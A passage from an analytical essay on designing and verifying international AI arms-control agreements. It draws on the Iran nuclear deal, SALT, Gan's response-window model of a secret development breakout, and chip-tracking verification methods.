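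Students playing anonymously for about 30 Swiss francs are a rough stand-in for governments, which can agree beforehand on how they will respond to each kind of breach. Some evidence suggests that agreeing to a link matters. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) reports an experiment on linking trade to a shared goal such as limiting climate change. Groups did better when a link required a large enough majority than when any one player could impose it. A package that Washington and Beijing wrote together might therefore hold better than one Washington imposed by attaching new conditions to chip exports.

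### Promises that reverse at different speeds

The formula also assumes that each state can take back its concession as soon as it catches the other cheating. Suppose instead that B has scrapped its drones and needs an extra year to rebuild them. A could then cheat and get a benefit of 6 for two years rather than one. It would comply only if δ² were at least 4/6, which raises its threshold for δ from 0.67 to 0.82. A is more tempted to cheat the longer B would take to reverse its concession.

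In the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, the two sides' promises differed greatly in what kept each side from breaking them. Iran had to make physical changes to its nuclear programme before it got relief from sanctions. USIP's *Chronology of Nuclear Deal Implementation* reports that by mid-November 2015 Iran had removed 4,500 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and had about 10,000 left to remove. By January, according to the Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, January 21*, it had cut the number at its Natanz plant from over 16,000 to 5,060 and filled the core of its Arak reactor with concrete. It had also shipped 25,000 pounds of enriched uranium abroad.

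US Energy Secretary Moniz said in *Statement from Secretary Moniz on Implementation Day* (2016) that Iran's "breakout time", roughly how long it would need to make the material for a bomb, had risen from two or three months to at least a year. According to the Arms Control Association, sanctions eased only after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirmed Iran's steps.

The United States had mainly promised to stop enforcing its sanctions, a promise that a president could reverse with a signature. Trump did so in 2018. Iran kept to the deal at first and then resumed the banned work (Davenport, 2025, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). It could not recover the uranium it had sent away, so it had to make more. By June 2025 it had 441 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, while the deal had allowed 300 kilograms enriched to 3.67 per cent.

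The enforcement condition does not explain the American withdrawal very well. Trump withdrew because he thought the deal was worth less than his predecessor had, not because he was cheating in secret or punishing Iran for a breach. Similarly, if a new government in State A valued B's limit on swarms at 3 rather than 6, A would lose more from its own limit than it gained from B's, and it would not comply at any discount factor.

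### How UN sanctions came back

The Western governments had better protection against a breach by Iran. According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Dispute Resolution Mechanism That Could Lead to the Snap Back* (2020), a complaint first went through up to 35 days of talks. If these failed, the complaining government could stop keeping its own promises and notify the UN Security Council. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution to *continue* the relief from sanctions, which any permanent member could veto. Without such a resolution, the old UN sanctions returned automatically, and nobody could veto their return. This procedure is known as *snapback*.

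Britain, France and Germany began the first stage of the Iran nuclear deal's dispute process in January 2020, after Iran stopped observing the deal's enrichment limits. Within three weeks they extended the talks indefinitely, according to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*. They notified the UN Security Council of Iran's noncompliance on 28 August 2025. On 19 September only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions relief, Mishra (2025) reported in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*. The sanctions returned on 28 September.

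Snapback restored the sanctions in law, as its designers intended, but Iran did not return to the limits. It said it would suspend an arrangement it had made with the IAEA less than three weeks earlier. A year later, China and Russia still rejected the legitimacy of the UN committee that oversees the sanctions and were blocking its work, according to *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026). Both are among the countries best placed to weaken the sanctions.

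The 2015 Iran nuclear deal is a hard test for snapback, the provision that restores UN sanctions if Iran breaks the deal. When Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025, Iran had little reason to expect much from complying, because the United States had left the deal in 2018 and Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites that June.

Iran now seems less willing to make a concession it can't quickly reverse. Its highly enriched uranium and access for inspectors were still obstacles to a new agreement in November 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026). Iran sent its stockpile abroad in 2015, but RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that it refuses to do the same with this uranium. It may be refusing because the United States withdrew from the nuclear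 deal in 2018, though the uranium is also its most valuable bargaining asset.

### Instalments

Governments that expect their rival to cheat can divide a bargain into instalments. B could retire 500 drones at a time, and A could stop tracking missiles in one region at a time. If either side quit, the other would have lost only one instalment.

Smaller steps alone do not make cheating less tempting, but the prospect of a larger deal does. If A and B carried out only half of their exchange, A would give up 2 and get 3, and its threshold would still be 0.67. Suppose instead that they begin with half and move to the full exchange a year later if both have complied. By cheating in the first year, A would keep the 2 but lose a net gain of 2 in every later year, so its threshold would fall to 0.5. Once the full exchange was in force, its threshold would return to 0.67.

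A deal in instalments is weakest after the last instalment, so it needs some benefit that continues only while both sides comply. In an AI trade, rented computing would serve this purpose better than delivered chips, because Washington could supply it month by month, whereas the other side would keep the chips even if it broke its promise.

The order of the instalments also matters. The second experiment by Montez and colleagues suggests starting with the promise that is hardest to keep, then moving at once to an easier one that both sides would be sorry to lose. For example, A and B might carry out the tracking and swarm limits each spring, and exchange information about AI testing each summer only if both had complied.

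### Simultaneous steps

Neither side wants to go first, especially with a concession that is slow to reverse. Iran spent months dismantling equipment before it received any sanctions relief. A and B could instead act on the same day, with inspectors watching B seal a batch of drones while A shuts down a group of sensors.

This would not remove the difference in how quickly each side could reverse its concession. B could reduce the difference by putting its drones in sealed storage instead of scrapping them, as Iran did with its dismantled centrifuges. If B could return them to service as soon as it caught A cheating, A's threshold would fall from 0.82 to 0.67. But B could also break its own promise sooner.

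Simultaneous steps are of little use for software, because no inspector could confirm that A had switched off every copy of a tracking program.

### Partial suspension

A state that finds a violation can respond without ending the whole agreement. Egel and Vaynman recommend a response in proportion to the breach, because withdrawal means renegotiating everything from the beginning. They point out that the Soviet Union violated the ABM Treaty by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The treaty survived, the two governments concluded the missile treaty of 1987 while the dispute continued, and Moscow addressed the violation only in 1989. From the ABM Treaty onwards, American and Soviet agreements also set up joint commissions where officials could discuss suspected violations privately.

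A temporary suspension would limit the damage from a false alarm, but it might be too weak to deter real cheating. Suppose A and B agree to suspend their exchange for a fixed time after a breach. B would gain 3 by cheating for one year and lose 4 for each year of suspension, so a one-year suspension would deter B if its discount factor were at least 0.75. A would gain 4 by cheating and lose only 2 for each year of suspension. A two-year suspension could never deter A, because A values later years less than the present one and would therefore count the total loss as less than 4. A three-year suspension would deter A if its discount factor were at least about 0.81. A treaty might therefore need a longer suspension for the state that gains less from the deal.

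The treaty would also have to define proportionate responses in advance. For example, if B exceeded its drone limit by up to 10 per cent, the treaty could allow A to resume tracking in one named region until B returned to the limit. A cyberattack that nobody could clearly trace might lead only to an urgent meeting of a joint commission.

### Snapback in an AI trade

A snapback penalty takes effect automatically unless both governments agree to stop it, so nobody has to decide under pressure whether to punish cheating. Without it, a government that discovers cheating may hesitate to respond because it fears a crisis or because its own companies profit from the deal.

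Snapback, in which one side withdraws its concessions if the other breaks its promise, works best for concessions that can be withdrawn quickly. If China broke a limit on drones, Chinese companies' licences to rent American chips in other countries could lapse 30 days after a formal complaint. American missile tracking could also resume quickly. But neither side could take back the published weights of an AI model or secrets that the other had learned from its tests.

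Automatic penalties also need a safeguard against false complaints, because a state that wanted to leave the agreement could invent a violation. Russia argued in 2025 that the European governments had no right to use snapback because they had skipped the required dispute procedure. The Security Council could not settle such an argument between Washington and Beijing, since each has a veto there. The two governments could require a short investigation before the penalty took effect, though a state that was cheating would benefit from the extra time.

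None of these devices would have kept the United States in the Iran deal, because Trump wanted to leave and was willing to do so openly. A leader who faced a penalty at home might hesitate. *Linkage Politics* (1997) uses a model of repeated games to show that cooperation at home and cooperation abroad can support each other when breaking a promise in one damages the other. If A's leaders lost even 1 point at home for cheating, A's threshold would fall from 0.67 to 0.6. Senate approval of a treaty might add such a penalty. The Iran deal lacked that approval because President Barack Obama never submitted it as a treaty. But the Senate had approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2, and Bush still left it without asking Congress.

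## Seeing a violation in time

A penalty deters cheating only if the cheat expects its rival to notice. When two states promise different things, one promise may be much easier to verify than the other. Suppose the United States capped its largest data centres and China promised that people would choose the targets of its armed drones. China could check the American promise by counting buildings and estimating how much electricity they use. The United States could count Chinese drones but might see no outward sign if new software let them choose their own targets.

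Older arms treaties usually gave inspectors something to measure. The missile treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) says inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Nuclear inspectors can also distinguish reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring the uranium's enrichment. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that a data centre has no such physical trace to distinguish a permitted computation from a forbidden one.

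*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes two properties that make a technology hard to limit: how hard it is to tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armies and the civilian economy rely on it. A missile silo is easy to recognise and has no civilian use, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Data centres fall in between, because outsiders can find the large ones but cannot see what they are computing. Targeting software is harder to monitor than a fermenter because there is no physical object to find.

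### When inspectors would learn too much

Governments seldom let a rival's inspectors look at everything, even though doing so could settle most doubts about compliance. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that would help the rival in a war.

In their model, one state might secretly build a weapon and the other watches for it. A deal has to meet a *transparency requirement*, meaning that the rival is likely enough to discover cheating that it isn't worth trying. If we ignore discounting, the state that could arm will comply when

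[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to build the weapon succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the reward for complying, which a cheating state loses once its rival finds out. G is the gain from having the weapon, and k is the cost of trying to build it. The model assumes that a finished weapon always becomes known, so λ also appears on the left.

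The more decisive a weapon is, the more closely the rival has to watch for it. Suppose λ is 0.2, S is 15 and k is 1. Monitoring then has to catch an unfinished effort one time in three if the weapon is worth 40, and two times in three if it is worth 60.

The deal also has to meet a *security requirement*. What the inspectors learn must not help their own government so much that it would rather attack or build up its forces than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman show that the two states could always make a deal, however tempting the weapon, if inspections revealed only whether each state was complying. The obstacle is that inspections can also reveal other secrets kept in the same places.

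Coe and Vaynman's cases fit this well. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed Washington would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, governments limited battleships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces, which would have required inspectors. Britain feared inspectors would discover its weaknesses. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. The problem therefore arose in some very large arms races, but this doesn't show that it was the main reason each of them continued.

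In the earlier example, State A limits its AI tracking of State B's mobile missiles, and B limits its drone swarms. To check A's promise, B would need to know which sensors A uses and what its software does with the data. That knowledge would also help B hide its missiles, so A would almost certainly refuse. B's promise is easier to check, because inspectors could count drones at factories and depots. But if B kept missile launchers at the same sites, the inspectors would give A some of the information that A had promised not to collect.

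A like-for-like limit offers some protection against this, because each side exposes the same kind of secret. In an unlike exchange, each side exposes a different part of its armed forces, and one may have much more to lose.

How many secrets an inspection exposes also depends on the type of government. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections expose fewer in a country with a free press and privately owned facilities, where much of what inspectors would see is already public. The same inspection would therefore usually expose more in China than in the United States. The difference would be smaller for targeting systems, which both governments keep secret.

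Better technology may not solve the problem. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the theory to AI and warns of a feedback loop. A state worried about spying restricts what inspectors can see. Opponents of the agreement in the other state then cite the remaining uncertainty to demand more access, which makes the inspected state more worried. AI speeds up this loop because software that can detect a forbidden training run in a set of records can also reveal how a laboratory works.

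Daley also argues that governments decide politically how much checking is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven, but neither government got its number from seismologists. The talks failed to produce a full ban, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

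### What outsiders can check today

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements start with chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of these proposals by how few chips the forbidden activity can need before each method stops working. It finds that states could probably keep track of new chips, because very few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Inspectors could also control the data centres they know about, if necessary by cutting the power, but finding hidden ones is harder.

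The table gives their estimates for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Sizes are in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Chips | Power | What a satellite could see | Likely to find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or very large chillers on a small building | Yes, mostly |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Much harder |
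| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | No |

The 10,000-chip limit comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But a government can also hide a site deliberately, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could not rule out a secret facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if it did. They think roughly a million of the world's about 20 million AI chips may have no traceable owner.

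Whether this is good enough depends on the limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. If each chip does about 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would reach that total in three days, and 1,000 chips, which a satellite might well miss, would need a month. Two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷, which would take the 10,000 chips about eight years. Satellites could help to police the higher limit, but policing the lower one would depend on tracking the chips themselves, so the treaty would also ban groups of more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites.

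Inspectors could start counting chips now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates visits to data centres as ready to use, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a less intrusive method, in which a trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. The method is new, and someone who extracted the chip's secret key could make another machine answer in its place.

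Checking what the chips are doing is harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests several methods:

- **Accounting for chip time.** A data centre records everything its chips do, and inspectors rerun a sample of the work to check the records. The operator then has to show that too little time is left over for a forbidden training run. The two states would need a computing site that both trusted for the reruns.
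- **Restricting connections.** Operators link chips in groups of, say, 128, with only a narrow connection to the outside. Text from a finished model fits through it, but the much larger flow of data between groups in training does not.
- **Talking to people.** Interviews and protection for whistleblowers can uncover almost any kind of violation, including changes to software.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concludes that many agreements could probably be verified if governments want it badly enough, because physical access can often make up for missing technology, but that most of the methods need years of research. Even when a treaty grants access, governments may not use it. The paper notes that no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever used the surprise "challenge inspections" that it allows.

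None of this shows how an army uses a model once it has one. A monitor would have to know about and watch every copy of the model, including any inside weapons. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider adding a tamper-proof processor to each AI chip to check or enforce agreed rules. They think this could work in data centres but call its use in weapons "quite speculative". Nobody knows how to turn a promise such as "a human approves each target" into a rule that a chip can check, or how to stop an army from swapping the chip for an unrestricted one when a war begins. A chip would have difficulty detecting even that it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was carrying parcels or bombs.

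### Gan's model of the response window

The *response window* is the time a state has to detect and answer a violation before the violation becomes decisive. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this window using two countries that agree to pause the development of more capable AI. One is six months ahead. Either could attempt a *breakout*, a secret advance meant to succeed before the other can respond.

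Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, starts by assigning a value to each outcome. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over the future is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one of them breaks out successfully. Pausing lowers a country's payoff by 0.2, and developing AI lowers it by 0.8. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value rises with the number of countries that race.

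| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond | 20% | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival breaks out | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

A country that discovers a breakout in time will start racing again, because racing gives it 1.0 and continuing to comply gives it only 0.6. So a country that cheats gets 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and 3.2 if the rival does not, compared with 2.5 for complying. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 per cent.

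That is a low threshold for deterrence, but meeting it does little to guarantee safety, because a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time.

The next step turns this chance into an amount of monitoring. Gan assumes that evidence of a breakout turns up at random, at an average rate of *m* findings a month. Over a window of *w* months, the chance of at least one finding is 1 − e^(−*mw*). For this to reach 32 per cent,

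*m* × *w* ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) = 0.383

Gan uses 0.383 as a measure of how tempting a breakout is. With a 12-month window, deterring one requires 0.032 findings a month (0.383 ÷ 12). Halving the window would double the monitoring needed.

Monitoring also lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m*, where *m* is the number of findings a month. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, the shortest workable window is 0.383 ÷ 0.056, which is 6.89 months before rounding.

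The window shrinks even if both countries comply. At first, the lagging country would need 12 months to catch up in secret. That is longer than its six-month lag because it has been learning mostly from the leader, and it has less left to learn as it gets closer. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that their compute doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later can catch up faster.

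| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The payoff falls below 1.0, the value of racing, at month 18.9. If the countries also agreed to do equal amounts of safety research and verified it, the pause would be safer and so worth more, and the agreement could last until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to month 31.8. After that, the planned 36-month pause would end before a breakout could succeed, so the model no longer applies.

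These dates depend on inputs that Gan chose, and they are not forecasts. Gan writes that there is no evidence on which to base the values for survival and control. Doubling the cost of monitoring would rule out the agreement from the start, and a two-month delay in responding would end it at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. The model leaves out false alarms and the harm inspections can do to a state's security, which Coe and Vaynman describe.

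Gan counts a breakout as successful when the cheat overtakes the paused leader, even though in the simulation the leader would restart on schedule and still reach the most advanced AI first. The model therefore applies only where a temporary lead is valuable in itself. More generally, it shows that a country can't tell much from a visible lead in AI about how much time it has to respond.

### Two promises with different windows

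In Gan's model, both countries make the same promise, but the calculation also works when their promises differ. Suppose the United States caps its training compute and China promises to keep people in charge of choosing drone targets. Suppose also that a secret American violation would take 12 months to become decisive, while a Chinese one would take only four, because an army can quickly install new software across its fleet. Gan's other assumptions stay the same, including a single level of monitoring for both promises.

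| Response window | Findings needed per month | Monitoring cost to each state | Payoff if both comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.032 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6.89 months | 0.056 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 months | 0.096 | 2.59 | −0.09 |

Either side would pay for enough monitoring to produce at most 0.056 findings a month. That is enough to check the American promise, but checking the Chinese one would take far more, 0.096 a month. The exchange fails because Washington will not cap its compute in return for a promise it cannot afford to check.

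The two states could save money by monitoring each promise separately. If half the price applied to each promise, each state would pay 13.5 × (0.032 + 0.096), or about 1.72, which is still more than the 1.5 it gains. With separate monitoring, the drone promise would need a window of at least 4.8 months.

Even this is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that a finding about software costs no more than one about data centres. If inspectors have no reliable way to detect changes to targeting software, extra money will not produce many findings.

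Negotiators could instead ask China to limit the number of its drones, or make cheating less useful. With a four-month window, the exchange would work if a successful violation were worth about 2.87 rather than 3.2, which would roughly halve the gain from cheating rather than complying. China might do this by keeping most of its drones far from the coast, so that new software alone would give it little advantage.

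A faster response would also lengthen the window for detecting a violation. If a violation becomes decisive after eight months and the rival needs four months to respond, the window is four months. If the rival kept its own drones in storage and could respond within one month, the window would be seven months, just above Gan's minimum.

### Promises that change in value

Two unlike promises can start out balanced and become unbalanced over time. Suppose that, under the earlier terms, A gives up 4 a year and gets 6. Better sensors then raise what A gives up by 20 per cent a year, while better software makes each permitted drone more dangerous and so reduces what A gets from B's promise by 10 per cent a year.

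| Year | Cost to A of its own limit | Value to A of B's limit | A's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 4.9 | −0.9 |

By the third year A would be better off without the deal, even though B had complied throughout. A might start cheating earlier, since it would have little left to lose. Technical progress can also make a like-for-like limit outdated, but it is more likely to affect both sides in the same way.

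Limits on compute drift in this way as training becomes more efficient. Daley adds that a model can become more capable without new training if it spends more computing time on each answer. Scher and colleagues would let the parties change their thresholds after the treaty took effect, and would also restrict research on better training methods. That would slow the drift but require much more intrusive checks, including interviews with researchers.

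On a *review date*, the parties must meet and consider new terms while the agreement stays in force. For an unlike exchange, this date should come before either side expects to lose from the deal (in the example, before the end of the second year). The parties should also review how quickly they need to detect cheating. In Gan's model, discovering a breakout after ten months is soon enough at the start of the pause but too late a year into it, because by then the cheat needs only 8.6 months to catch up.

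An *expiry clause* ends the agreement unless both sides renew it. It keeps a state from being stuck with a bad bargain and can limit what a cheat gains. If a violation takes four months to become decisive and the agreement lasts three months, the other side will be free to act before the cheat can win. But this works only if inspectors check again before each renewal. Otherwise a secret programme could continue from one term to the next, a case that Gan does not model. Both limits should expire together, unlike those of SALT I.

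Expiry also gives each side leverage. New START, the 2010 treaty with Russia, was due to expire in February 2021. Some American experts wanted only a short extension, on condition that Russia negotiate about weapons the treaty did not cover, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*. President Biden instead extended it for five years without conditions, and it expired in February 2026. A deadline can force a negotiation, but if it fails, both sides lose limits they might have preferred to keep.

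### Would only one side comply?

Dodge and Hochberg argue that an AI agreement would in practice bind only the United States, because American courts and agencies would enforce it while the Chinese Communist Party would prevent its enforcement in China. They compare this to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet cheating during the Cold War. They also think verification is nearly impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and help with a cyberattack at noon with "no inspectable change in inventory".

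The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which also published their article, adds that Washington is slow to act when it does find cheating, and that it tends to protect the negotiating process and keep complying long after its opponents have stopped.

Some of this is persuasive. Journalists, courts and company employees would make a secret American violation risky, and China has fewer such checks. The United States would therefore need more inspections in China than China would need in the United States. But a closed state gives up more by allowing inspections, so China would have the stronger reason to refuse them. Different inspection rules for the two countries might be sensible, but Beijing could easily see them as an insult.

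The historical evidence is weaker. The Soviet Union built an illegal radar but kept to the SALT I ceiling on submarine launchers. The United States does not always stand by its agreements either. An open society may find it hard to cheat in secret, but a new government can openly withdraw from an agreement, as the United States did from the Iran deal.

Coe and Vaynman's theory also suggests that a state's honesty matters less than Dodge and Hochberg think. If monitoring is good enough, a government that wants to cheat will still comply, because it expects that its rival would catch it. The argument against an agreement is then strongest for promises that nobody can check, such as those about how an army uses a model. It is much weaker for promises about large data centres, although Dodge and Hochberg say that computing power is not "amenable to inspections or ceilings" either.

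Their own proposal also depends on tracking chips. They want the United States to deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools and cloud computing for as long as it can, which they estimate at five to ten years. Yet they describe how smugglers allegedly hid the destination of Nvidia servers in Singapore, and how at least eleven Chinese organisations sought restricted American chips through cloud services. If the United States cannot track where chips go, both export controls and treaties will fail. If it can, it already has part of what it needs to verify a limit on compute, and an agreement could also give it access inside China, which export controls never will.

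## Why a balanced trade can still look unfair

Even if each side could catch the other cheating, both governments would still have to defend the trade at home. Trading unlike limits is hard to defend because people mean different things by "fair", and a trade that is fair in one sense is often unfair in another.

### Three standards of fairness

Under *equal limits*, both states may keep the same number of weapons or must follow the same rule. Under *equal sacrifice*, both give up the same amount. Under *equal security*, neither is in more danger than the other once the agreement is in force.

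This example returns to the trade of missile tracking for drone swarms, using invented numbers. State A has 40 tracking satellites and 1,000 attack drones. State B has 10 satellites and 10,000 drones. A agrees to scrap 20 satellites and B to scrap 5,000 drones. As before, A loses 4 points of military value from its limit and B loses 3 from its own. Before the deal, B expected 40 per cent of its mobile missiles to survive an attack by A, and A expected 50 per cent of the aircraft at its forward bases to survive an attack by B's drones. The deal raises both figures to 70 per cent.

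| Standard | State A | State B | Fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal limits | Keeps 20 satellites and 1,000 drones | Keeps 10 satellites and 5,000 drones | No |
| Equal sacrifice, by share | Gives up half its satellites | Gives up half its drones | Yes |
| Equal sacrifice, by military value | Gives up 4 | Gives up 3 | No |
| Equal security | 70% of its aircraft survive | 70% of its missiles survive | Yes |

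A critic in A could complain that B keeps five times as many drones, and a critic in B could complain that A keeps twice as many satellites. Changing the numbers to meet one standard of fairness would violate another. If A insisted that B also give up 4 points, B would have to scrap about 6,700 drones, assuming each is worth the same. More than 70 per cent of A's aircraft would then survive, and B could say that A had become safer than B.

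Governments tend to pick the standard that suits them. In Vienna, NATO wanted equal ceilings and the Warsaw Pact wanted equal percentage cuts. Equal security comes closest to what governments care about, but it depends on estimates of a war that has not happened, so it is the easiest to distort. In the START talks of the 1980s, both superpowers said they wanted *strategic stability*, a balance in which neither is tempted to strike first. Cameron (2025) argues in *Negotiating Primacy* that each used the idea to justify its own aims and that the 1991 treaty followed Washington's version. American negotiators restricted Soviet advantages in numbers and left their own lead in high technology unrestricted.

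### The Jackson amendment

SALT I allowed the Soviet Union more missile launchers than the United States. The Nixon administration argued that the two sides were still equally secure because American bombers, overseas bases and warheads made up the difference. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who supported large defence budgets, responded by demanding equal limits.

Krepon recalls in *The Jackson Amendment* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) that Jackson could not stop the agreements, which only two senators opposed. He proposed an amendment to the resolution approving the missile freeze. It asked the president to make sure that any future treaty allowed the United States at least as many "intercontinental strategic forces" as the Soviet Union. Krepon thinks Jackson wanted to strengthen the American position in the next talks and to give himself a standard for attacking whatever came out of them.

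Jackson replied to the administration's list of American advantages by saying "You cannot freeze technology" and that in a permanent treaty "technology cannot substitute for numbers", according to a newspaper article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972). The White House began supporting him after he dropped a harsher proposal that threatened to cancel the freeze. The Senate passed the amendment by 56 votes to 35 on 14 September 1972 (Voteview, *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*). Eleven days later the House accepted the Senate's version by 308 to 4 (Voteview).

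U.S. Congress' *Public Law 92-448* (1972) contained two kinds of equality. It endorsed a declaration by Nixon and Brezhnev that called for each side to recognise the other's security interests "based on the principle of equality". It also included Jackson's clause, which demanded equality in the size of forces. SALT I was supposed to achieve equality in security interests by allowing the two sides' forces to differ in size.

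Jackson's definition of equality also shifted during the debate. On 3 August he asked for the same number of land-based and sea-based missiles. On 11 August he wanted equal launchers "taking into account of throw-weight", and on 7 September he included bombers. Under the SALT I ceilings, the Soviet Union led by about 650 missile launchers, but counting bombers would have reduced its lead to about 300. Counting throw-weight would have made the Soviet advantage look larger. A treaty could pass one of these tests and fail another, so the shifting definition gave Jackson more latitude in judging it.

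He was right, though, that the offsets were insecure. Defence Secretary Melvin Laird had told senators that American forces would remain adequate if Congress approved the programmes he recommended, including the Trident submarine, the B-1 bomber and a system to defend missile silos. Of those three, only Trident was still viable by the time the freeze expired in 1977, according to the Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979). The foundation was campaigning against SALT II, but its complaint was reasonable. A later Congress or president could cancel offsets that were not in the agreement, and President Carter did cancel the B-1.

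### Equal totals at Vladivostok

Jackson's amendment was only a request, but the next agreement was to be a treaty, which 34 senators could block, and 56 had voted with him. Senior officials saw Jackson as the key figure, according to the OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history. Nixon let him choose the general who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks. In *Letter From President Nixon to Senator Henry Jackson* (1974), Nixon assured him that American negotiators were giving particular attention to the size of both forces, "taking account of throw weight".

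Before the talks resumed in November 1972, American officials had agreed to start from equal totals of missile launchers and bombers. They considered setting the total at the American level of 2,200, the Soviet level of 2,500 or about 1,500. Kissinger doubted that Moscow would come down to the American level or that Congress would pay to build up to the Soviet one.

He was still interested in an unlike trade, and over breakfast at the Pentagon on 30 August 1974 he asked whether the United States could let the Soviet Union have more launchers in return for an American lead in missiles with multiple warheads. Schlesinger dismissed the idea at once. The newest American submarine missile had multiple warheads but was too weak and inaccurate to destroy Soviet silos, so he saw little value in having more of them. Schlesinger wanted to reduce the Soviet lead in throw-weight. Jackson was therefore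 not the only obstacle to offsets, since Schlesinger opposed this one and Brezhnev had turned down a similar trade that March.

At Vladivostok that November, Ford and Brezhnev set the shared ceiling on launchers and bombers at 2,400, which was 200 above the American level of 1972 and 100 below the Soviet one. The United States could now build more weapons, but it mostly did not want them and was still 116 below the ceiling four years later. The administration benefited more from having a number it could show to the Senate.

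The two governments still made an unlike trade, but outside the totals. Moscow gave up its demand to count American nuclear aircraft in Europe and Asia, which Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* places among the earliest disputes in the talks. Washington stopped insisting on cuts in the largest Soviet missiles. They could hardly have written this trade as a difference in totals, because Jackson's amendment covered only "intercontinental" forces. Any extra Soviet missiles allowed as an offset would have counted under the amendment, but the American aircraft overseas would not.

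Equal totals did not end the argument in the United States. In American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The United States and SALT* (1979), a supporter praises SALT II for placing equal ceilings on both sides, while an opponent says it "only appears to be equal" and fails Senator Jackson's standard. The treaty allowed the Soviet Union 308 heavy missiles and the United States none. Jackson also opposed it, even though the administration had given up much of its freedom to trade unlike limits to satisfy him.

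### Who made the offer

People also tend to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it, a tendency called *reactive devaluation*. The psychologists Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and their colleagues tested for this in 1986 by stopping pedestrians in the United States and describing a plan for both superpowers to halve their long-range nuclear weapons immediately and eliminate the rest over the following years. Gorbachev had proposed the plan, but the researchers told some people it came from Reagan and others it came from unnamed policy analysts. They counted only the answers of people who said the plan was new to them.

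| Supposed author | Thought the plan favoured the United States or treated both sides evenly |
|---|---|
| Reagan | 90% |
| Policy analysts | 80% |
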